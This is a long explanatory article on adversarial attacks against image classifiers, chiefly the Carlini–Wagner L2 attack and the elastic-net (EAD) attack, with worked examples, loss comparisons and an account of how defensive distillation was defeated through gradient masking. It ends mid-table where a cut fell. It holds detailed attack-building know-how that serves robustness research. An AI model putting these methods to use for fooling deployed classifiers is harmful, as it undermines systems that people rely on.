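# Adversarial attacks with L1 and L2 penalties: how they are built, how well they transfer, and whether detectors catch them

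## What is an adversarial example, and how is the size of a perturbation measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, a model labels a photograph correctly, an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice, and the model gives the altered copy a different label, often with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and produced such copies for every network they studied. Usage has since widened, and Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, prefers to count any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, including his own phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag. Work on attacks with L1 and L2 penalties uses the older sense, in which the difference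 between the original and the altered copy is called the perturbation, written δ.

The size of δ matters because, without a limit on it, anyone could change the label by swapping in a different picture. Two well-known attacks keep δ small by penalizing its size. The Carlini–Wagner attack of 2016 penalizes L2 distortion, and the elastic-net attack (EAD) of 2017 penalizes both L1 and L2 distortion.

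### Classifiers and the pictures they sort

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers and picks one class from a fixed list. A greyscale picture has one number per pixel and a colour picture has three, for red, green and blue. Each number usually ranges from 0, for none of that colour, to 1, for the full amount. The classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit because softmax keeps the scores in the same order.

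Suppose a digit classifier with three classes gives "7" a logit of 5, "1" a logit of 3 and "9" a logit of 1. It predicts "7" with a probability of about 87%. To change the prediction to "1", an attacker has to close the gap of 2 between the logits for "7" and "1", by lowering the first, raising the second, or both.

Most of the experiments use three image datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 28 by 28 greyscale pixels (784 numbers each). CIFAR-10 contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 numbers each) in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes. Inception v3, a network that researchers often attack, takes these photographs as input at 299 by 299 pixels (268,203 numbers each).

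### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs one particular wrong class. Goodfellow illustrates the targeted case with an intruder trying to enter a secure building that uses face recognition at the door. The intruder gains nothing if the system mistakes them for a random stranger, so they have to be mistaken for somebody with access.

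Some target classes are much easier to reach than others. A handwritten 4, for example, is already close to a 9. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, therefore report results for three cases. The average case uses a target chosen at random from the wrong classes. The best and worst cases use the easiest and hardest targets, which they find by attacking every wrong class. (On ImageNet they try 100 random targets, because attacking every class would take too long.) When Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST, the average perturbation was nearly twice as large in the worst case as in the best case, so figures for different cases shouldn't be compared with each other.

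The attacker's knowledge matters just as much. With full access, called the white-box setting, the attacker has the network's architecture and all its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients, which show which way to change each pixel to move a score and how strongly the score responds. Without such access, an attacker can rely on transfer, which means building the example on their own model, the source classifier, and then trying it on the victim classifier. According to Goodfellow, the attacker can train the source classifier on their own data and rely somewhat on luck, or, if the victim accepts queries, train it to copy the victim's outputs, which raises the transfer rate.

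Szegedy and colleagues gave the first measurements of transfer between neural networks. On MNIST they trained one network with two hidden layers of 200 units and another with two hidden layers of 100. Examples built on the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, and examples built on the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Random noise of a greater average size fooled neither network, so the size of the perturbations doesn't explain the transfer. These figures are for untargeted transfer, which counts any wrong answer. Targeted transfer is harder because the second network has to make the same mistake as the first.

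### Four ways to measure a change

Researchers mostly measure the size of δ with one of four Lp norms. (L0 isn't strictly a norm, but researchers treat it as one.) The table defines them and applies them to two perturbations of a 100-pixel greyscale image. One changes a single pixel by 0.5, and the other changes every pixel by 0.05.

| Distortion | What it measures | One pixel changed by 0.5 | All 100 pixels changed by 0.05 |
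|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of pixels that differ | 1 | 100 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes, Σ\|δᵢ\| | 0.5 | 5 |
| L2 | Euclidean length, √(Σδᵢ²) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L∞ | largest single change, max \|δᵢ\| | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The L2 entry on the right is √(100 × 0.05²) = √0.25 = 0.5, so the two changes are the same size in L2. The single-pixel change is one tenth as large as the other in L1 and ten times as large in L∞.

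The gap between L1 and L2 distortion can be wider in larger images. For a given L2 distortion, L1 distortion is lowest when only one number changes, where the two are equal, and highest when the change is spread evenly over all n numbers, where L1 is √n times L2. That factor is 10 for the toy picture, 28 for MNIST and about 518 for a photograph at Inception's resolution. Minimising L1 therefore favours large changes to a few pixels, while a limit on L∞ favours small changes to all of them. L0 counts altered pixels directly, but it changes only in whole steps, so it gives an optimiser no gradient to follow. Chen and colleagues use L1 partly as a substitute for L0 that can be optimised.

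Differences in units often cause confusion. Many papers keep the 0–255 scale of image files or write limits as fractions of it. For example, an L∞ limit of "8/255" is about 0.031 on the 0–1 scale. Szegedy and colleagues divide the sum of squared changes by the number of pixels before taking the square root, which makes their figures much smaller than the L2 distortion. Their average of 0.058 for one MNIST network corresponds to an L2 distortion of about 1.6.

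### Constraints, penalties and two families of attack

An attacker wants both a small perturbation and a definite mistake, but has to trade one against the other. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than 100 attack implementations, sorts attacks by which of the two they hold fixed. Below, "loss" means a number that rises as the classifier does worse on the correct label.

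- A fixed-budget attack maximises the loss at x + δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. The attacker chooses the budget ε in advance and does as much damage as it allows.
- A minimum-norm attack minimises ‖δ‖ₚ, subject to the classifier getting x + δ wrong. The attacker insists on a mistake and looks for the smallest change that produces one.

In both, the pixel values of x + δ have to stay between 0 and 1.

The condition ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε is a hard constraint, meaning every solution must satisfy it. An algorithm can easily enforce it by moving δ back inside the limit after each step. The condition in the minimum-norm problem, that the label changes, is harder to handle because it is either met or not, so it has no gradient for the algorithm to follow.

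Szegedy and colleagues got around this with a penalty. A penalty puts a price on something without forbidding it. In the form that later attacks use, the attacker minimises a single sum,

size of δ + c × misclassification loss,

where the misclassification loss is now a smooth quantity that falls as the classifier moves toward the wrong answer, and the loss weight c sets how much that counts against distortion. If c is too small, the cheapest option is to leave the picture almost untouched, and the attack fails. If c is too large, the attack succeeds with a bigger change than it needed. So the attacker solves the problem for several values of c and homes in on one that just works. (Szegedy and colleagues attached the constant to the size instead, which comes to the same trade.) For a convex loss this method would give the exact minimum. Neural networks aren't convex, so the result is only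 an approximation, and a better optimiser may well find something smaller.

The Carlini–Wagner attack and EAD are both minimum-norm attacks that work through a penalty. Neither caps the distortion, so a 100% success rate is unremarkable, and the informative number is the average or median distortion. For a fixed-budget attack, the distortion is set beforehand and the success rate is the result. The two measures are linked because the median distortion is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed. To put both families on one scale, Cinà and colleagues rerun each fixed-budget attack with different values of ε, first doubling or halving it and then narrowing the range, until they find the smallest budget that works for each picture.

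### Fast gradient methods and adversarial training

The simplest fixed-budget attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compute the gradient of the loss J at the original picture and move every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)), where y is the correct label. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). In the L1 or L2 version (FGM), the attacker steps along the gradient, rescaled to the chosen length. In a targeted attack, the step lowers the loss on the target class instead. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, take many smaller steps and clip the result back to within ε of the original after each one. Papers call this iterated form I-FGM, I-FGSM or the basic iterative method. It is essentially the same as projected gradient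 descent (PGD), the name used by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who start their runs from random points inside the limit. On 50,000 ImageNet pictures, Kurakin and colleagues found that the iterated attack fooled Inception v3 more often than the single step at moderate budgets, with finer perturbations.

Adversarial training is a defence in which the developer adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM and reduced the error rate of one type of MNIST network on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later used PGD, a stronger attack, in the same way.

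### Distortion and what people see

Lp distortion only roughly approximates what a person would notice. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric measures human perception perfectly. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation or shift is almost invisible but can produce a large Lp distance. In an MNIST example from Goodfellow, a particular 4 and a particular 9 are 2.83 apart in L2, while a 4 with random noise of up to 0.3 on each pixel is 4.8 from its clean original. Researchers still use norms because they are precise and easy to apply, since an image close enough to a labelled one can be given the same label without asking a person. Goodfellow calls the resulting set-up a "toy game" that is useful for basic research but doesn't model real attacks.

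In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested whether L1 distortion matches what people notice. Participants increased a perturbation step by step until the picture looked just noticeably different from the original, and the analysis kept the 42 who passed the attention checks. On a picture of a panda, the median L1 distortion at that point was about 4,190 for FGSM noise over the whole image and about 35 for changes to 96 scattered pixels (converted to the 0–1 scale). The two values would be similar if people judged by L1 distortion, but they differ by a factor of roughly 120. A change concentrated in a few pixels can therefore be noticeable even when its L1 distortion is low.

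No Lp norm fully captures how noticeable a change is, whatever the value of p. Sen and colleagues altered 288 red values in a picture of a cat, scattering them at random in one version and gathering them around the eyes in another. At the same strength, the two changes have the same size under every Lp norm, but people noticed the change around the eyes at a median strength of 37 out of 255 and the scattered one only at 62.

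More recent work finds that L∞ limits also track visibility only loosely. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a study of attacks on models that read both images and text, showed ten people pictures from four attacks with the same L∞ limit of 16 on the 0–255 scale. They picked out 84% of the pictures from one attack and about 30% from each of two others. In *VeilLens* (2026), two attacks shared a limit of 8 on the same scale, but one had 7.7 times the perceptual distance of the other on LPIPS, a measure that compares pictures using a neural network's internal features. The attack with the larger distance altered 99.3% of the pixels, and the other altered 61.3%.

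## How does an L2 penalty turn misclassification into an optimisation problem?

The L2 attack of Szegedy and colleagues takes a picture x and a target class t and minimises the penalised sum

c‖δ‖₂ + loss(x + δ, t), with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

For a classifier with a softmax output, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the target class t. The loss is about 2.1 when that probability is 12% and about 0.1 when it is 90%.

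Szegedy and colleagues minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that estimates a function's curvature from its most recent gradients and so needs fewer steps than plain gradient descent. One variant accepts lower and upper limits for each variable, which can keep pixels within their valid range. Since c multiplies the distance, its best value is the largest that still produces the target label. The paper specifies the smallest, which appears to be a slip. Carlini and Wagner later restated the method with the squared distance ‖δ‖₂². Squaring doesn't change which of two perturbations is smaller, but it makes the penalty smooth at δ = 0, where the unsquared distance has a kink.

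The L-BFGS attack worked well but was slow. Szegedy and colleagues used it to make AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, classify randomly chosen photographs as ostriches. Over 64 examples, the typical change was about 1.7 levels out of 255 per colour value. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) timed the L-BFGS attack at more than 4 seconds per picture on a small MNIST network and more than 50 seconds on a CIFAR-10 network. Their own attack took 0.11 and 1.1 seconds on the same networks.

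DeepFool is fast because it uses geometry to estimate where the nearest decision boundary is. Suppose a classifier has two classes and a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, and the label depends on the sign of f. The shortest path to the other label then runs parallel to w and has length |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. With a score of 2 and a ‖w‖₂ of 4, that distance is 0.5. For a network with many classes, DeepFool approximates every score by a linear function around the current picture, calculates the distance to each wrong class and moves the picture to the nearest boundary. The network isn't actually linear, so the picture may keep its old label, and DeepFool repeats these steps until the label changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to make sure the picture crosses the boundary. DeepFool can't target a chosen class, and it doesn't try to shrink a perturbation that already works. Even so, its perturbations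 were slightly smaller than those of the L-BFGS attack on every network where the paper compares the two.

### Seven candidate losses

Carlini and Wagner kept the weighted sum but moved the constant to the other term:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

In principle, f should be zero or negative exactly when the classifier outputs the target class. To find which f works best, they tried seven candidates on 1,000 random cases, with 20 values of c for each and 10,000 optimisation steps per value. The ranking was the same on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so they published only the MNIST figures. The table gives those for the tanh method of keeping pixels in range, explained below. The average case uses a random target and the worst case uses the hardest one.

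| Loss | What it measures | Success, average case | Mean distortion, average case | Success, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 | 100% |
| f₂ | how far the target's probability is behind the highest other one | 44% | 3.22 | 18% |
| f₃ | a smoothed version of f₂ | 44% | 3.47 | 17% |
| f₄ | how far the target's probability is below 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 | 24% |
| f₅ | a logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 | 100% |
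| f₆ | how far the target's logit is behind the highest other one | 100% | 3.47 | 100% |
| f₇ | a smoothed version of f₆ | 100% | 3.53 | 100% |

The low distortion for f₂ is misleading because the mean covers successful attacks only, and f₂ succeeded on fewer than half of the cases, presumably the easier ones. Among the four losses that always succeeded, f₆ produced the smallest changes. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst performer, which is too harsh given their own figures. It never failed, and its perturbations were about 25% larger than those of f₆. (All these distortions are well above the ones they report for the finished attack on MNIST, so they are useful only for comparing the losses with each other.)

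### Why one value of c has to suit the whole search

Carlini and Wagner attribute the differences to how steep each loss is at different points between the original picture and the adversarial example. The constant c stays the same throughout a run, so it can only balance the two terms if the slope of the loss stays roughly the same too. A loss that depends on probabilities can be almost flat at the start, because a confident classifier gives the target class a probability near zero and small changes to the picture leave it there. The same loss becomes steep close to the boundary between the two classes.

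The measured average gradient for f₁ was 2⁻²⁰ (about one millionth) around the original picture and 2⁻¹ (one half) at the closest adversarial example. The squared penalty has a slope of 2d at a distance d from the original, so gradient descent settles where the two slopes cancel, at 2d = c × (slope of the loss). With a loss slope of one millionth, c has to be about two million for the picture to move a distance of 1. But near the boundary, that c makes the loss term about half a million times as steep as the distance term, so the optimiser takes whatever route lowers the loss fastest and effectively ignores distortion. A search for the best constant for f₄ gave an average of about a million.

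Logits don't have this problem. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from each of the first 1,000 test pictures in both datasets to its adversarial example, and found that the target's logit changed almost linearly along this line (correlation above 0.9). A loss made from logits therefore has a similar slope at the start and end, so a single c can work for the whole run.

This account is convincing for f₄, but less so for cross-entropy. The slope of a logarithm doesn't vanish when the probability is tiny, so cross-entropy on the target class should give a usable gradient from the start. In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) find that cross-entropy on the target class "works fine", whereas cross-entropy on the correct label is mostly flat inside the region of that label, so its gradient is little help in leaving that region. It is hard to tell which of the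 two Carlini and Wagner tested, because their formula for f₁ names the target class but the note under it defines the loss for the correct one. Their formula for f₅ also has a misprint, since it takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive.

### The logit loss and the confidence margin

The final attack uses f₆ with one addition, the confidence margin κ:

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

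Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for class i. The inner part is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, so it is positive when another class has the highest logit and negative when the target does. The outer maximum stops the loss from falling below −κ.

This example uses the three-class digit classifier from before, which labels the picture "7", and the target is "1". The table shows the loss as the picture changes.

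| Point in the search | Logits for 7, 1, 9 | Lead of "1" | Loss, κ = 0 | Loss, κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original picture | 5, 3, 1 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| nearly there | 4.2, 3.8, 1 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| just across | 3.9, 4.1, 1 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| well across | 2.5, 5.5, 1 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| margin reached | 1.5, 6.5, 1 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| beyond the margin | 1, 7, 1.5 | 5.5 | 0 | −5 |

With κ = 0, the loss stops falling as soon as "1" takes the lead, when its probability is only about 54%. With κ = 5, the loss keeps falling until the lead is 5 and the probability is about 99%. In the last row the runner-up is "9", so the lead is 7 − 1.5 = 5.5, and "7" no longer affects it.

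In the attack code, *l2_attack.py*, Carlini (2016) writes the loss as max(0, gap + κ), where the gap is the inner part of the formula. This only adds a constant κ to the original function, so the gradients are identical. When checking for success, the code also subtracts κ from the target's logit before finding the highest class, so with κ = 5 a picture that the classifier labels "1" with a lead of 3 counts as a failure. For an untargeted attack, the code requires some wrong class to lead the correct one by κ. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 for their main results. A higher κ requires more distortion but can help an example transfer to other classifiers.

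### Why the solution lies just across the boundary

The zero in the κ = 0 column determines where the attack ends up. Suppose the gap of 2 between the logits closes evenly as the distance d goes from 0 to 1, so the loss falls at a rate of 2 up to the boundary and stays at zero beyond it. The attacker minimises d² + c × (2 − 2d) before the boundary and d² after it. If c is below 1, the total is lowest at d = c, so with c = 0.6 the picture stops at a distance of 0.6 and keeps its old label. If c is 1 or more, the total is lowest at d = 1, exactly on the boundary. Going further would add distortion without reducing the loss.

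With κ = 5, the same calculation gives a solution at a distance of 3.5, where the lead reaches 5, and c must be at least 3.5 to get there. Requiring more confidence therefore increases both the distortion and the value of c the attack needs.

In practice the picture oscillates around the boundary. Zhang and colleagues describe how the loss vanishes once the picture reaches the margin, and the distance term then moves the picture back towards the original until the loss reappears. These oscillations are one reason the attack needs so many steps. Because of them, the last picture in a run may well be on the wrong side of the boundary, so the code checks every step and keeps the successful picture with the lowest L2 distortion.

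### Keeping pixels in range

Carlini and Wagner wanted to use optimisers that don't accept limits on their variables, so they compared three ways of keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. The first clips the picture after every step. This can cause problems for optimisers with momentum, because they base each step partly on earlier ones and don't take the clipping into account. The second clips the picture only inside the loss function. If a pixel's value goes far above 1, its gradient is then zero, which gives the optimiser no indication that lowering the value might help.

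The third method, which they adopted, replaces each pixel with a new variable w that can take any value:

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1).

The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side lies between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, a w of 1 gives 0.88 and a w of 3 gives 0.998. The optimiser can therefore change w freely and still produce a valid picture.

The benefit of tanh is mostly convenience. For f₆, clipping after each step gave a slightly smaller average-case distortion (3.41) than tanh (3.47), while clipping inside the loss gave 4.11. Tanh also makes pure black and pure white correspond to infinite values of w, so Carlini's code first shrinks the pixel range by a tiny factor. Even then, pixels at these extremes, including the black ones that make up most of an MNIST image, start on a nearly flat part of the curve, where changing w barely affects the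 picture.

Carlini and Wagner chose the Adam optimiser, which keeps running averages of each variable's gradient and squared gradient to set a separate step size for each variable. This helps with the flat parts of tanh, because a variable with consistently small gradients still takes steps of a reasonable size. Plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, found equally good examples but took much longer. Adam came within 5% of its final result after 1,000 steps in 92% of cases, though they ran it for 10,000 to be thorough.

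Gradient descent can still get stuck at a point where every small step makes the result worse, even though a better solution exists elsewhere. The paper therefore proposes several runs from random starting points near the original picture, no farther from it than the smallest distortion found so far. Carlini's code is simpler and always starts from the original.

### The search for c

On MNIST with f₆, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. When c was above 1, it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger than necessary. In the simple example above, any c above the threshold gives the same answer, but on a real network a large c makes the optimiser reduce the loss first and the distortion only later. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c for which the attack succeeds.

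Carlini's code starts at c = 0.001 and multiplies it by 10 after every failure. After the first success, it repeatedly tries the midpoint between the highest c that failed and the lowest c that worked. Suppose that the attack on some picture needs a c of at least 0.4. The nine rounds then go as follows:

- 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 fail, and 1 succeeds.
- 0.55 succeeds, 0.325 fails and 0.4375 succeeds.
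- 0.381 fails and 0.409 succeeds.

Each round restarts Adam and runs up to 10,000 steps, for a total of up to 90,000 steps per picture. The code returns the successful picture with the lowest L2 distortion across all rounds, so the search doesn't have to end on the best c as long as it tries a value close to it.

The smallest successful c is a good choice but not always the best one. Carlini and Wagner compared the distortion it produces with that of the best c they could find for the same picture. The distortion was within 5% of the best in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%.

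The search over c also takes up most of the attack's running time. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) mention in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that users can speed up the attack by fixing c, and some software does this by default. Torchattacks, a library of attacks for the PyTorch framework, sets c to 1, runs 50 steps and omits the search. A c of 1 suits the MNIST network above, but it could be too small for another network or for a large κ. Results labelled "CW" can therefore come from a much weaker attack than the original, and a defence that resists the short version may not resist the full one. When Cinà and colleagues compared attack libraries, they also found implementation faults that kept many attacks from finding better solutions or from running at all. Newer attacks, such as the one in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient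 Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019), avoid the search over c.

### Rounding to real pixel values

The optimiser can set a pixel value to any number between 0 and 1, but an ordinary image file stores only 256 levels, from 0 to 255, so Carlini and Wagner round each value to the nearest level at the end. Rounding makes little difference to large perturbations. They report that it rarely affects a fast gradient sign attack that changes every pixel by 0.1, or about 25 levels.

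Carlini and Wagner's own perturbations are far smaller, with an average L2 distortion of 0.32 for untargeted examples on ImageNet. Spread evenly over all 268,203 numbers in the picture, that would be about a sixth of a level each, and rounding would remove it. Real perturbations are uneven, so part of them survives, but rounding can still push an example that sits just across the boundary back to the other side. When that happens, Carlini and Wagner try changing one pixel value at a time by a single level until the attack works again. This repair never failed, and they report success rates for the rounded pictures. Carlini's code, however, returns unrounded values, so anyone who uses it has to round them separately. Zhang and colleagues argue that every attack should produce a rounded picture, since an attacker who wants to publish an image has to save it in a file.

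### How well the attack did

Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test pictures in each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 had classified correctly. The attack succeeded on every picture for every kind of target. The table gives the mean L2 distortion. DeepFool has only one column because it can't target a chosen class.

| Dataset | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner, easiest target | Carlini–Wagner, random target | Carlini–Wagner, hardest target |
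|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

The fair comparison is between DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack on its easiest target, since both accept whichever wrong class is closest. DeepFool's perturbations were 1.6 times as large as the Carlini–Wagner attack's on MNIST, 5 times on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 times on ImageNet. For the hardest target, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed perturbations with an L2 norm of 0.51 on CIFAR-10, still smaller than DeepFool's, and 2.22 on ImageNet.

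The CIFAR-10 figure needs a small correction because the network was only 80% accurate, and in the best case a picture it already misclassifies needs no change. If about a fifth of the pictures counted as zero, the average for the others was about 0.21. Even if DeepFool's average included no such zeros, its perturbations would still be four times as large.

Part of the improvement comes from extra computation. DeepFool stops at the first success, while the Carlini–Wagner attack runs for thousands of steps to make the change smaller. Carlini and Wagner report that their L2 and L∞ attacks are typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, although none took more than a few minutes per picture. The extra time is usually worthwhile for measuring a classifier's robustness, because a weak attack makes the classifier look safer than it is.

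Nearly all the altered MNIST digits looked the same as the originals. One of the few that looked different was a 7 that the network classified as a 6. Carlini and Wagner also altered completely black and completely white images so that the network classified them as each of the ten digits, though none of the results looked like a digit to a person.

### Defensive distillation

The attack became well known mainly because it defeated defensive distillation, which then seemed to be one of the strongest defences. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) adapted this defence from a method for training a small network to copy a large one. The defence uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before taking exponentials. A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal. For example,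 logits of 5, 3 and 1 give probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2% at T = 1, but about 34%, 33% and 33% at T = 100.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training pictures at the same temperature and record the probabilities. These "soft labels" might say that a badly written digit is 60% a 7 and 40% a 1.
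3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network into use.

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels, altering at most 112 input values. They attacked 100 pictures from each dataset, targeting all nine wrong classes for each picture. At T = 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on normal pictures changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported a similar result on MNIST for the fast gradient sign method, whose success rate fell from 88.03% to less than 1.5%.

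Their explanation was that distillation makes the network less sensitive to small changes. With the logits fixed, a higher temperature does reduce the effect of each pixel on the probabilities. They argued that the network keeps this lower sensitivity in its weights after the temperature returns to 1, though they said this needed more formal analysis. The measured gradients seemed consistent with their argument. The average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the network without distillation.

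### Why the defence only hid the gradient

The weak point is the assumption that the logits stay fixed. During training at T = 100, the network has to produce confident probabilities even though the softmax divides its logits by 100, so it learns to make the logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, checked this on MNIST and found that the mean L1 norm of the logits was 5.8 in the normal network and 482 in the distilled one.

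When the temperature returns to 1, the large logits remain. Suppose they are now 500, 300 and 100. The second class has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers that these networks use, so the computer rounds both the probability and its gradient to 0. An attack that follows the gradient of the probabilities then has no direction to move in, a problem researchers call gradient masking. The boundary between the classes may still be just as close as before.

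The simplest remedy is to divide the logits by T again before computing the gradient. Carlini and Wagner did this, with two smaller changes, to the same kind of few-pixel attack that Papernot and colleagues had used. It reached the target class on 96.4% of MNIST pictures and changed 36.4 pixels on average. Against a normal network, the modified attack succeeded 86% of the time with 45 pixels, so the distilled network was, if anything, slightly easier to fool. (They had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so the comparison isn't quite fair.)

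The L2 attack doesn't need the remedy because it never uses the softmax. Its loss depends on differences between logits, which have a usable gradient however large the logits are. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner ran the attack on distilled networks trained at T = 100 and again succeeded on every picture. They also showed that the L-BFGS attack no longer got stuck when it used the logit loss, so the choice of loss mattered more than the choice of optimiser.

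This explanation doesn't account so well for the fast gradient sign method, which still failed after they divided the logits by T. They said they couldn't explain why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later reported that much simpler attacks, including a targeted gradient sign method, get past defensive distillation.

Distillation made the L2 attack somewhat harder. For random targets on MNIST, the average distortion rose 25%, from 1.76 to 2.2. Carlini and Wagner conclude that the defence adds "almost no value", and they have good evidence for this on MNIST, where they trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found practically no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the distortion the attack needed. On CIFAR-10, though, the average distortion rose about 80%, from 0.33 to 0.60. That is still a tiny change to a picture,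 about three levels out of 255 per colour value if spread evenly, and the attack still never failed.

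## What changes when an L1 penalty is added?

The elastic-net attack (EAD) adds the L1 norm of the perturbation, multiplied by a constant β, to the Carlini–Wagner objective. The logit loss and the search over c stay the same. The new term favours perturbations that leave most pixels unchanged, but it has a kink at zero that ordinary gradient descent handles badly. Chen and colleagues, who took the penalty from statistics, therefore also switched to an optimiser from research on problems such as sharpening blurred images.

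### The elastic net in regression

Linear regression predicts a quantity, such as a patient's blood pressure, from a weighted sum of features. If there are thousands of features and only a few hundred patients, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, so statisticians add a penalty on the size of the weights. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, which makes the weights smaller but rarely makes any of them exactly zero. The lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero and leaves a short list of features. The lasso does less well with correlated features, because it tends to keep one from each group and drop the rest.

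Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proposed combining the L1 and L2 penalties. On real and simulated data, their method often predicted better than the lasso, which uses only the L1 penalty, and gave similarly sparse models. Strongly correlated features also tended to enter or leave the model together, which Zou and Hastie call the grouping effect. To see why, suppose two features are copies of each other and need a combined weight of 6. The L1 penalty is 6 whether the weights are 6 and 0 or 3 and 3, so it favours neither. The L2 penalty, the sum of squares, is 36 in the first case and 18 in the second, so adding it favours the even split.

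### The attack's objective

The attack applies the same two penalties to the changes in a picture:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

Here f is the logit loss with its confidence margin κ. Pixel changes take the place of regression weights, so where the lasso would drop a feature, the attack leaves a pixel alone. The squared L2 term has no constant of its own, which means that β alone sets the balance between the two penalties. (Chen and colleagues also call L1 distortion the "total variation" of the perturbation. In image processing that name usually means something else, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels.)

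With β = 0, the objective is the same as in the Carlini–Wagner attack. The two attacks minimise it with different algorithms, but the resulting distortion is nearly the same. For random targets on MNIST, Chen and colleagues measured an average L2 distortion of 1.95 with their algorithm and 1.97 with the Carlini–Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10, both averaged 0.392.

The effect of β depends on the size of the pixel changes. Changing a pixel value by d adds βd + d² to the penalty, so the penalty grows at a rate of β + 2d. The L1 term contributes the constant β and the L2 term contributes 2d, so the L1 term contributes more to this rate until d reaches β/2, after which the L2 term does.

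### Why L1 favours a few pixels

Suppose, for example, that a linear classifier scores a two-pixel image as 3x₁ + 4x₂ plus a constant. The current score is 2 and the label changes when the score reaches 0, so the attacker has to lower 3x₁ + 4x₂ by 2.

The change with the least L2 distortion is (−0.24, −0.32), which is parallel to the weights, as in DeepFool. It lowers the score by 3 × 0.24 + 4 × 0.32 = 2. Both pixels change because the first small change to any pixel adds almost nothing to the squared penalty, so moving x₁ a little adds less than moving x₂ even further.

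L1 distortion is the same however a given amount of change is split between the two pixels. A unit of change lowers the score by 4 in the second pixel but only 3 in the first, so the attacker should put all of the change into the second, which gives (0, −0.5).

The elastic-net solution lies between the L1 and L2 solutions. At the best solution, lowering the score slightly further adds the same penalty through either pixel, so (β + 2a)/3 = (β + 2b)/4, where a and b are the sizes of the two changes. Combined with 3a + 4b = 2, this gives a = 0.24 − 0.08β and b = 0.32 + 0.06β. The first change reaches zero at β = 3 and stays zero for larger β.

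| Penalty | Change | L1 distortion | L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
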